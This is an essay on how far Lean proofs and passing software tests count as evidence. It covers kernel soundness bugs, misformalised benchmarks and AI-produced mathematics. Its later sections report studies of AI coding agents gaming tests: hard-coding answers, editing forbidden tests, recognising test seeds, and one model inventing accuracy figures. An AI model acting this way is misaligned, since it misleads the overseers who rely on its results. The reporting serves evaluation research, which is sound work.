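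The user still relies on the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware, the comparator program and the soundness of Lean's logic. The user must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, since the submission might have rewritten the challenge. The challenge also has to state the intended problem. In an example from Comparator's documentation, a challenge requires the solver to say whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true or false, and to prove the answer correct. A solver can answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and then correctly prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the Riemann hypothesis does. For challenges that leave a definition open in this way, the documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person.

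Strict checking also takes time. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Bailey objected that rechecking everything with the kernel suits a high-profile result but not the training of an AI model. Axiom Math takes the same view in *verify proof*, the documentation for a proof-checking service. To handle many proofs quickly, the service assumes that Lean itself is behaving correctly. Axiom Math acknowledges that a creative adversary could exploit this assumption and refers users with untrusted proofs to slower tools.

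### Attacks on the kernel

All of these procedures ultimately rely on some kernel. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. The standard way to demonstrate one is to prove `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof. A forger can then use the proof of `False` to prove any other statement.

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel would accept a certain kind of definition even if it contained a variable that nothing had introduced. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), which fixed this on 22 July, describe the danger as limited because an attacker's code would have to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, which keeps such code separate from the kernel, was not affected.

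#### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for almost a century.

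Kumar's proof contained no placeholders or extra axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a version of Nanoda about a week old. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready one hour later, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The fault was in how the kernel handles types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To check such a type, the kernel builds a simplified auxiliary version of it. If the original had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary version omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for that parameter. An author could supply something meaningless and derive a contradiction from it. The part of Lean that processes ordinary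 source code does catch the error, so the forger had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but the older version had an unrelated bug that left one of the names in a certain kind of expression unverified. The forged proof put such an expression in the spot that Lean's kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected the proof on the day Kumar published it.

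The two discoveries came close together, which is a little suspicious. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models had just become good enough to make such discoveries.

The notes to Lean 4.32.2 (2026), released on 28 July, say that the bug could be exploited even through comparator, and they advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update Nanoda too. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, discusses the affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

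#### The August faults

The discovery led to a closer inspection of the kernel. The notes to Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve kernel changes. Five of them fix definite soundness problems, including the two from July. Only one of the three new problems could have got past comparator when it used Lean's kernel alone.

Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's developers shipped the fixes on 21 August and described them in the notes to Lean 4.34.0 (2026), released on 14 September.

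One bug was in how the kernel stored the results of its comparisons. When the kernel had found that A is the same as B and that B is the same as C, it also recorded that A is the same as C. That inference is correct, but the kernel's test can't find every such match on its own, so it might return "no" for A and C at first and "yes" later. A carefully built definition exploited this change so that one part of the definition no longer agreed with another. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from this bug, and Nanoda catches both.

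Another fault involved the separation of proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it forbids extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two "equal" proofs could yield different numbers. When the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a statement, it assumed it wasn't and skipped this safeguard. Nanoda accepted the forged proof in this case too. The developers believe that Lean4Lean, another checker, would have rejected it.

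Selsam's remaining fault was in how Lean manages memory, not in its logic. Lean counts the references to each object, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a forger could make that count overflow. The kernel might then keep using memory that Lean had already released, and the forger could use this to construct a proof of `False`. Checkers that don't run on Lean's own software were unaffected.

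The table shows whether comparator would have stopped a forged proof that relied on each fault. "Probably" marks an inference from the fact that, without Nanoda, comparator runs the proof through the same faulty kernel.

| Fixed in | Fault | Comparator with Lean's kernel only | Comparator with up-to-date Nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Definition with a stray variable | Stops it | Stops it |
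| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Lets it through | Stops it |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Two faults, in the module system and in internal names | Stops both | Stops both |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Some types not recognised as statements | Lets it through | Stops it |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Comparisons that depended on their order | Probably lets it through | Stops it |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Data extracted from a proof | Probably lets it through | Lets it through |
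| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Overflowing memory count | Probably lets it through | Stops it |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | Compiled string function | Stops it | Stops it |

So a user who followed the strictest procedure and kept both checkers current was exposed to one of these nine faults, which is a good record for the procedure. The kernel's record is less good, because on its own it would probably have accepted forgeries based on five of the nine, even with comparator's other precautions.

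### How many faults remain

If a checker accepts a proof of `False`, it has a fault. Repairing faults, however many, cannot prove that none remain.

The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable to the Collatz fault, so the official kernel contained it through all those releases before Gopinathan reported it. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the fault because a forger had to send the faulty definition directly to the kernel.

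Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all found different faults, which suggests that there are more. If different searchers kept finding the same ones, there would probably be few left. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. But Lean's developers fix each fault within days, so later searchers have little chance of finding it again, and the searchers may have looked in different places. That makes it hard to estimate how many faults remain. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more such cases; Brossard quotes him as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

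Adding checkers helps to the extent that they don't share faults. Lean (2026), a June presentation, lists several independent kernels and argues that disagreements between them expose bugs that neither would catch alone. But kernels differ in how independent they are. Lean4Lean also had the Collatz fault because its author had carried over that part of the official kernel's code. Nanoda's author wrote his own code but still made the same mistake about data and proofs as Lean's developers.

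The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, runs many checkers against a shared set of tests, including forged proofs that a sound checker must reject. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* is based on the Collatz proof. Fifteen of the 19 programs listed there reject it, while Lean's old 4.28.0 kernel accepts it. The 15 rejections may not all be independent, because at least some of the checkers on the site are adapted copies of others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, for instance, describes a variant of Nanoda that rejected all 49 forged proofs in the set at the time. Passing the set rules out the faults people have already turned into tests.

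A more ambitious approach is to prove a checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports such proofs for parts of Lean's kernel, and the work had already uncovered one soundness bug. Even a full proof would need its own checker, and it would cover only what it modelled. Selsam's memory fault lay in the software underneath the kernel. Another weak point was GMP, a widely used arithmetic library. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), older versions of GMP contain bugs that can make Lean give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's own Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

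Ordinary users face less risk than the list of faults suggests. All three of Selsam's exploits and the Collatz proof needed deliberately constructed input, so there is little reason to think that mathematicians have triggered these faults by accident and filled their libraries with false theorems. An honest mistake is very unlikely to get past the kernel, but a forger who knows of an unrepaired fault can get a false proof past it every time. The DeepSeek case falls between these two, because nobody designed the forgeries but training selected for whatever passed.

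The known forgeries also came to light quickly. Gopinathan's report came three days after the Collatz proof was published, and Trail of Bits and Selsam reported their own forgeries. But somebody was bound to check these proofs, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts and a proof of `False` is an obvious sign that something is wrong. A forged proof that a program never reads past the end of a file would look like thousands of genuine proofs, and could well go undetected for longer.

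Anyone can still inspect a stored proof, because it keeps all of its steps. After somebody repairs a checker, anyone can run old proofs through the new version. Brossard recommends this to organisations that use Lean for security-critical software.

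## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

A proof that passes a sound checker is hard evidence for the formal statement it proves. The reader usually wants to know whether an informal claim is true, such as a claim in a paper or the claim that a program is safe to run. Somebody has to translate that claim into the formal language, and the checker doesn't check the translation. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim is a misformalisation, and a valid proof of it may provide no evidence for the claim.

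### A theorem about nothing

Take the claim that every integer below −2 or above 2 has a square greater than 4:

for all x, if x < −2 or x > 2, then x² > 4

Suppose the translator writes "and" instead of "or":

for all x, if x < −2 and x > 2, then x² > 4

No integer is both below −2 and above 2, so nothing could be a counterexample to the second statement. Logicians count it as true and call it vacuous. It would be just as true with any other conclusion. Lean accepts this, for example:

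```lean
theorem outside (x : Int) (h₁ : x < -2) (h₂ : x > 2) : x * x = -1 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

In Lean, `exfalso` changes the goal to proving a contradiction, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, derives one from the two conditions. The proof has no placeholders or unusual axioms, and every sound kernel will accept it, so it is hard evidence for the formal statement. But the same two lines prove that x² is greater than 4 and that it is −1, so they are no evidence for the original claim about squares.

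The contradiction is usually harder to see. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, once included an Olympiad problem about infinite words that repeat with a minimal period N. To express "minimal", the formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period of every word and no word could meet the condition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) includes a model's proof that derives this contradiction and then concludes what the problem asked for.

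### Wrong definitions and missing conditions

A definition can also mean something other than what the reader expects. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that if you place n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, the default distance between plain pairs of real numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. If 500 points lie on a vertical segment one unit long, and 500 more on a matching segment one unit to the right, then by that measure every point on the left is exactly one unit from every point on the right, which gives 250,000 pairs. The same arrangement gives n²/4 pairs for any even n, so a formal version using this distance could be disproved in a few lines, even though the conjecture itself had stood for 80 years. *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison's formal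 version of the problem for testing AI systems, specifies ordinary straight-line distance.

Lean's arithmetic has similar traps. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. One formal problem asks for the day t on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean's natural numbers, however, 4 − 24 is 0 and the total is 180, so the correct answer can't be proved.

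An omission can make a theorem easier to prove, depending on what is missing. If the translator leaves out part of the conclusion, the prover has less to prove. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases of equality, but several versions of the benchmark miniF2F require only the inequality. Similarly, finding a prime with some property is easier if the translator omits the condition that the number be prime.

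Leaving out a condition on the objects a theorem covers has the opposite effect, because the theorem then covers more of them. Another CombiBench problem is to show that the lines joining 997 points have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The formal version didn't require the points to be distinct, so the statement was false, because all 997 could be in the same place and have a single midpoint.

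Even auditors can misjudge whether a formal statement matches the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the formal version of a linear algebra exercise as defective because it omits a condition they call essential, that a space is finite-dimensional. But the conclusion also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The formal statement is therefore more general than the textbook's, and a proof of it would also prove the textbook's claim.

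### Faults in the benchmarks

Their audit covered five collections of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. They ran automatic checkers over every problem in 13 releases of these collections, 10,318 problems in all, including many repeats. The checkers tried to derive a contradiction from each theorem's conditions and searched for small counterexamples. They also looked for axioms in the problem files and for risky arithmetic, such as a division where Lean couldn't prove that the divisor was nonzero.

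This produced 4,833 findings, of which the audit classes 398 as proven faults and the rest as warnings. The table gives one or two releases of each collection.

| Collection | Problems | All findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, version 2 | 488 | 193 | 8 |
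| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These counts aren't defect rates, because a single problem can trigger several findings and many warnings are harmless. The researchers labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real. ProverBench's 208 proven faults include 199 axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. FormalMath's 141 proven faults come to about 2.5 per hundred problems, and 55 of them are explicit counterexamples. The share of statements that misstate their problem could well be higher, because these checkers don't compare the statements with the English problems.

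Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither solved any of the faulty versions, which were unprovable, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three of the corrected ones and Kimina-Prover solved two. In ProofNet, repairing statements that had been too weak lowered the pass rates. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, their effects may offset each other and leave an overall score that looks plausible.

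The audit doesn't establish how often AI systems mistranslate mathematics. According to the audit, language models drafted most such benchmarks, but people have since corrected many of the statements. The audit also tested whether models could spot mistranslations in a smaller set of 92 problems, but these came from places where people had already reported or fixed errors, so they can't give a rate either. A useful estimate would need experts to compare a random sample of AI-written statements with the originals.

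### A counterexample that rested on unproved theorems

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and published a shorter version of the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain mathlib, writes in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that within a week the company Logical Intelligence told him its system had formalised the entire paper in Lean. He and a colleague looked at the file and found that it proved that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. The file didn't prove the theorem itself. That proof takes more than 100 pages and depends on a lot of theory that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

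If A is the deep theorem and B the counterexample, the file proved "if A, then B". This is acceptable, since mathematicians routinely build on published theorems, and A dates from the 1960s. But to conclude B, a reader needs a proof of A from elsewhere and must check that the formal version of A matches the published one. If the translator made A too strong, it may be false, and "if A, then B" is then vacuously true, like the theorem about integers both below −2 and above 2.

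Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) credits Buzzard with finding errors in the assumed theorems after the system's first attempt, which the system then corrected. By the company's count, the final proof is 33,087 lines long and assumes two textbook theorems, down from about 30 at the start. The announcement opens by saying that the company had "formally verified the result" and discloses the two assumptions further down. The company also ran comparator and reported no hidden axioms, but that check doesn't detect assumptions written into the theorem's own statement, because they aren't axioms.

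The gap closed within a month, when Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced on 26 June a complete formalisation that assumed nothing beyond the usual axioms. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean for it in three weeks. By comparison, Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write.

Knowing that a proof is complete doesn't tell a reader which version of the result it establishes. A project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, also refutes Erdős's conjecture using only the standard axioms. But according to its page, its theorem is weaker than the one in Morrison's problem, which requires the number of unit distances to exceed n by a fixed power. Either theorem would fit a headline saying that the conjecture is false.

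### OpenAI's October catalogue

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. The others rest on informal arguments, which need a different kind of check.

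Even for the formalised results, review of the statements had barely begun at release. Kang and Kim point out that the formalisation catalogue lists its own review status as unchecked. One entry is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which would be a historic theorem if the formal statement is right and the proof holds.

OpenAI had gone a little further with ten results it released in August. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release included a list of twelve main theorems, with each theorem's exact name, its file and the axioms it depends on. A reader could check twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages. But the stated review status was "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI system did the review.

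Outside experts have so far examined only parts of the October catalogue. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven of interest and only one that was formally verified. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. These are corrections to the manuscripts, and nobody appears to have published an independent review of the formal statements as a whole.

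A Lean file may also prove the right theorem without supporting the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published Lean files that it described as formalising the results of the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that one lemma in that paper claims a stronger estimate than its Lean counterpart, so the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

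Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a team that found such a mismatch. He thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two different proofs. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn the method may be learning a step that nobody has checked.

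### A verified program that still crashed

With software, the formal statement is a specification: a description of what the program must do. The library lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, compresses files and restores them. One of its main theorems is, roughly:

for all data under one gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data

This guarantee is useful because users need their files back unchanged. But the equation would also hold for a program that compressed nothing and returned its input both times. It doesn't limit memory use, and it covers only files that the library compressed itself, whereas an attacker can send any file. The library's other proofs cover more, including its handling of standard compression formats, but not everything a user depends on.

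In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes removing the theorems and documentation and asking a Claude agent to look for faults. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

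One was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. This code used the size an archive declared for its contents without checking it. A 156-byte file could declare several exabytes of contents, and the program would run out of memory trying to allocate space for them. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the declared size with the actual file.

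The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold, a type of fault that attackers often exploit. The fault affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

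A better theorem about archives could have exposed the first fault. No theorem about lean-zip's own code would have exposed the runtime fault, because such proofs assume that the runtime works. The test is still evidence for verification, since 105 million runs found no faults in the code that the proofs covered.

### Checking the statement

One remedy is for somebody other than the prover to write the statement first, as comparator's users do. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) offers a template that automates the comparison. This guards against a language model rewriting a question into an easier one and proving that instead, a problem that *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes. Running the comparison is easy, but it is harder to find someone to write the statement who knows both Lean and the subject.

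However, independence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The benchmark statements in the audit existed before the provers attempted them, and many were still wrong. Independence is also hard to arrange when an AI system chooses its own theorems. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself. If so, there may be no earlier statement to compare with the formal one.

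Human review can be quick if the definitions are familiar. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. After scanning the 1,076-line file for malicious code, he needed less than five minutes to check that it compiled, that the theorem stated what it should, and that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, whose definitions he could rely on without inspecting them.

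The unit-distance proof took more work to review. Logical Intelligence thanks five outside reviewers and three of its own mathematicians for checking the main statement and the two assumed theorems. The work in such a review depends on how many unfamiliar definitions and assumptions there are, not on the length of the proof. A person may need only a few minutes to review the statement of a million-line proof if it uses standard terms, but even a short proof may need a specialist if it concerns a newly defined object.

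A computer can also test a statement before anyone relies on it, by looking for contradictory conditions, trying small cases, or attempting to prove the opposite. A strong AI prover helps because a surprisingly easy proof is a warning sign. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of an Erdős problem. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until then. Open conjectures get less of this scrutiny because they have no proof yet. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of such statements, relies on careful human review to catch subtle inaccuracies.

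Language models can compare the formal statement with the English one, which the automatic checkers can't do. On the audit's 92 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the known errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. The run cost $13.71, or about 15 cents a problem. Gemini Flash without extended reasoning cost half a cent a problem and found 80% of the errors, with 28% of its alarms correct. Every model did poorly on errors that changed the logic without leaving out anything obvious, such as contradictory conditions. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may be better, but for now the main expense of this method is the time an expert spends on false alarms.

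## Passing tests and rerunnable code

Few programs come with a formal proof. Programmers mostly rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. AI coding systems cite passing tests as evidence that their code works, and their developers use tests to decide which attempts to reward in training.

The following Python program should tell whether a year is a leap year. Three tests come with it:

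```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024)
assert not is_leap(2023)
assert is_leap(2000)
```

Here `year % 4` is the remainder after division by 4, and each `assert` line raises an error if its condition is false. All three tests pass, but the program wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

A passing test is hard evidence, but it proves only that the program gave the expected result on one input, on one machine with particular versions of the surrounding software. The expected result may be wrong. Somebody who believes that 1900 was a leap year could add a test that has this as its expected result, and the program would pass that too. If the expected result is right, a single failure proves that the program has a fault, but no number of passes can prove a claim about all years.

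### What random tests can show

Passes can still make a serious fault unlikely. Suppose a program is wrong on a share p of its inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random. The program passes every test with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a correct program always passes, 300 passes are about 20 times as likely from a correct program as from one that is wrong on 1% of inputs.

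Rarer faults are much harder to exclude. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes the same 300 tests about 74% of the time, so a correct program is only about 1.35 times as likely to pass. Reducing the faulty program's chance of passing to 5% takes about 3,000 tests, or about three million if the fault affects one input in a million.

The result also applies only to inputs like the ones drawn. The leap-year program is wrong in three years out of every 400, so 300 years drawn at random from a full 400-year cycle would probably expose it. If the tester draws only from 1901 to 2099, the program will pass every test, because it is right about every year in that range. That may be good enough for a program that books hotel rooms, but not for one that dates historical documents.

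### When the producer can get at the tests

The calculation assumes that the program doesn't depend on which inputs the tester picks. A producer who sees the 300 inputs in advance can write a program that looks up the 300 answers in a table. This program always passes, even if it is wrong on every other input, so the false-pass rate rises from 5% to 100%. Adding tests doesn't lower the rate if the producer sees those in advance too.

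*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers in a table.

A producer can sometimes infer tests without seeing them. Many "random" tests start from a fixed number, called a seed, so they use the same inputs every time. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, describes a program that recognised its tests' seeds and returned prepared answers. A producer who can alter the tests can make them pass whatever the program does.

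All of these are test gaming, which means passing a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure it is rewarded for without achieving what its designers wanted. A milder version happens without any trick when a programmer keeps running the same tests and fixing whatever fails. The program ends up fitted to those tests, so the arithmetic for fresh random inputs no longer applies.

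### What rerunning code can support

When a paper or an AI system reports a result and supplies the code, a reader can rerun it. A successful rerun may show that the code runs, that it yields the reported number, or that the number supports the conclusion, and each of these claims needs a different check.

Whether code runs depends heavily on the environment. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported problem and pass tests it can't see. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the organisation leaves out 16 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, typically because tests need network access or software versions are incompatible. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a failed rerun doesn't necessarily discredit the original result, and two published scores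 may be based on slightly different sets of tasks.

Rerunning a script and getting the reported number again rules out a copying error, but it doesn't show that the script calculates the number from the data. A script that consists of `print(0.83)` yields 0.83 every time. To check, the reader has to change the data and see whether the number changes as it should.

In one task in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model, wrote plausible figures into the report and left an empty file where the trained model should have been. The submission check passed, because it looked only for a file and some numbers. A grader that recalculated the figures on hidden data caught the invention. (A written report of an experiment that nobody ran is harder to catch, since it may leave nothing to recalculate.)

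A number can also be reproducible and fail to support the conclusion. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all recite parts of some tasks or of their reference solutions, which are the human-written fixes. This material must have been in the models' training data. Anyone who reran the benchmark would get much the same scores, but those scores partly measure memorization, and OpenAI stopped reporting them as a measure of programming ability.

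### Experiments on test gaming

A gamed pass and an honest one look the same in a table of results. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest passes impossible by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. If the specification implies that f(2) is 4, for instance, the altered test requires 5, or one test requires 4 and another requires 5. They told the models to follow the specification, and to stop and point out any faulty test, so every pass violates those instructions.

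The experiment gave each of eight models up to ten submissions per task. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with one altered value each, GPT-5 passed 76%. On 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests although the instructions forbade it, and others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

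Small changes in the setting had large effects. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving it a way to hand the task back to a person cut its pass rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. When a test contradicts the documentation, a programmer may reasonably suspect that the documentation is out of date, so some of these passes could be misjudgements about which to trust, although the instructions had said which to follow.

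*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested agents on problems that mostly have an honest solution, and let them read and edit the visible tests. On 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did, although it modified the testing procedure once. Nine further problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

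Claude also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems. Such a program might solve small cases correctly and return a fixed answer for all large ones. It is debatable whether this is gaming or a best effort at a hard problem, but either way it can mislead a reader who sees only the passes.

Thaman gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts. Software searched the record of each run for signs that the model had taken one. The shortcut rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

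Harder versions of the same jobs raised the rate for all 13 models. It rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models and reached 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Because the samples were small, rates below 1% are based on very few runs. The small rise for either Claude model could therefore be chance, but a rise across all 13 models is less likely to be.

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues set 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The benchmark uses two sets of tests instead of looking for shortcuts. The agent sees the first set, which checks each feature separately. The second set is hidden and checks the features in combination. Twenty features need only 20 separate tests, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a program that passes the first set can still fail many tests in the second.

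Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between their visible and hidden pass rates tended to grow with the size of the program, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines. Among those with over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

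Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an honest programmer can also write two features that work separately but fail when combined. The gap does measure how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality, and that may be the more useful figure for somebody deciding whether to use it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) counted models' attempts to find the official fix instead of their passes. Gui gave eight models from five developers 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The models could not find the fix because the environment had no later version of the code and no network connection. Nearly all of the eight tried anyway, and 18 of the 20 tasks drew at least one attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only on a task about a faulty build system, where Gui considers its behaviour ordinary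 engineering.

Gui concludes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui observed the models only after training. Some of the flagged behaviour, such as listing the software installed on the machine, could be innocent on other tasks.

#### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5 has a rate of 76% in one of these experiments and 0.7% in another, because the experiments count different things.

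| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on tasks that no honest program can pass | GPT-5: 1% to 92%, depending on the tasks and instructions |
| Gabor and colleagues | Submissions that hard-code answers or tamper with the tests | Codex with GPT-5: 0.7% on clear problems, 4 of 9 on ambiguous ones |
| Thaman | Runs that take a shortcut, even if the answer is right | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
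| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Gaps of up to 100 points |
| Gui | Attempts to find the official answer, successful or not | Attempts on 18 of 20 tasks |

ImpossibleBench estimates how often a model obtains a false pass when it can't obtain a true one. This is close to what a receiver needs, but he would also need to know how often the model can't obtain a true pass, which may be rare on easy work. Thaman's rate includes runs that ended in a correct answer, and no attempt could succeed in Gui's experiment, so neither measures how often a passing program is wrong. The experiments also used different models, tools and instructions, and changing the instructions alone cut GPT-5's rate of false passes from 92% to 1%.

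### Tests that reject correct code

Some tests reject correct programs, which lowers the probability that a true claim passes, and others accept wrong programs, which raises the false-pass rate.

The second fault does more damage because the reliability of a pass depends mainly on how often wrong programs pass. If the tests reject every wrong program, any program that passes is correct, even if the tests also reject many correct ones.

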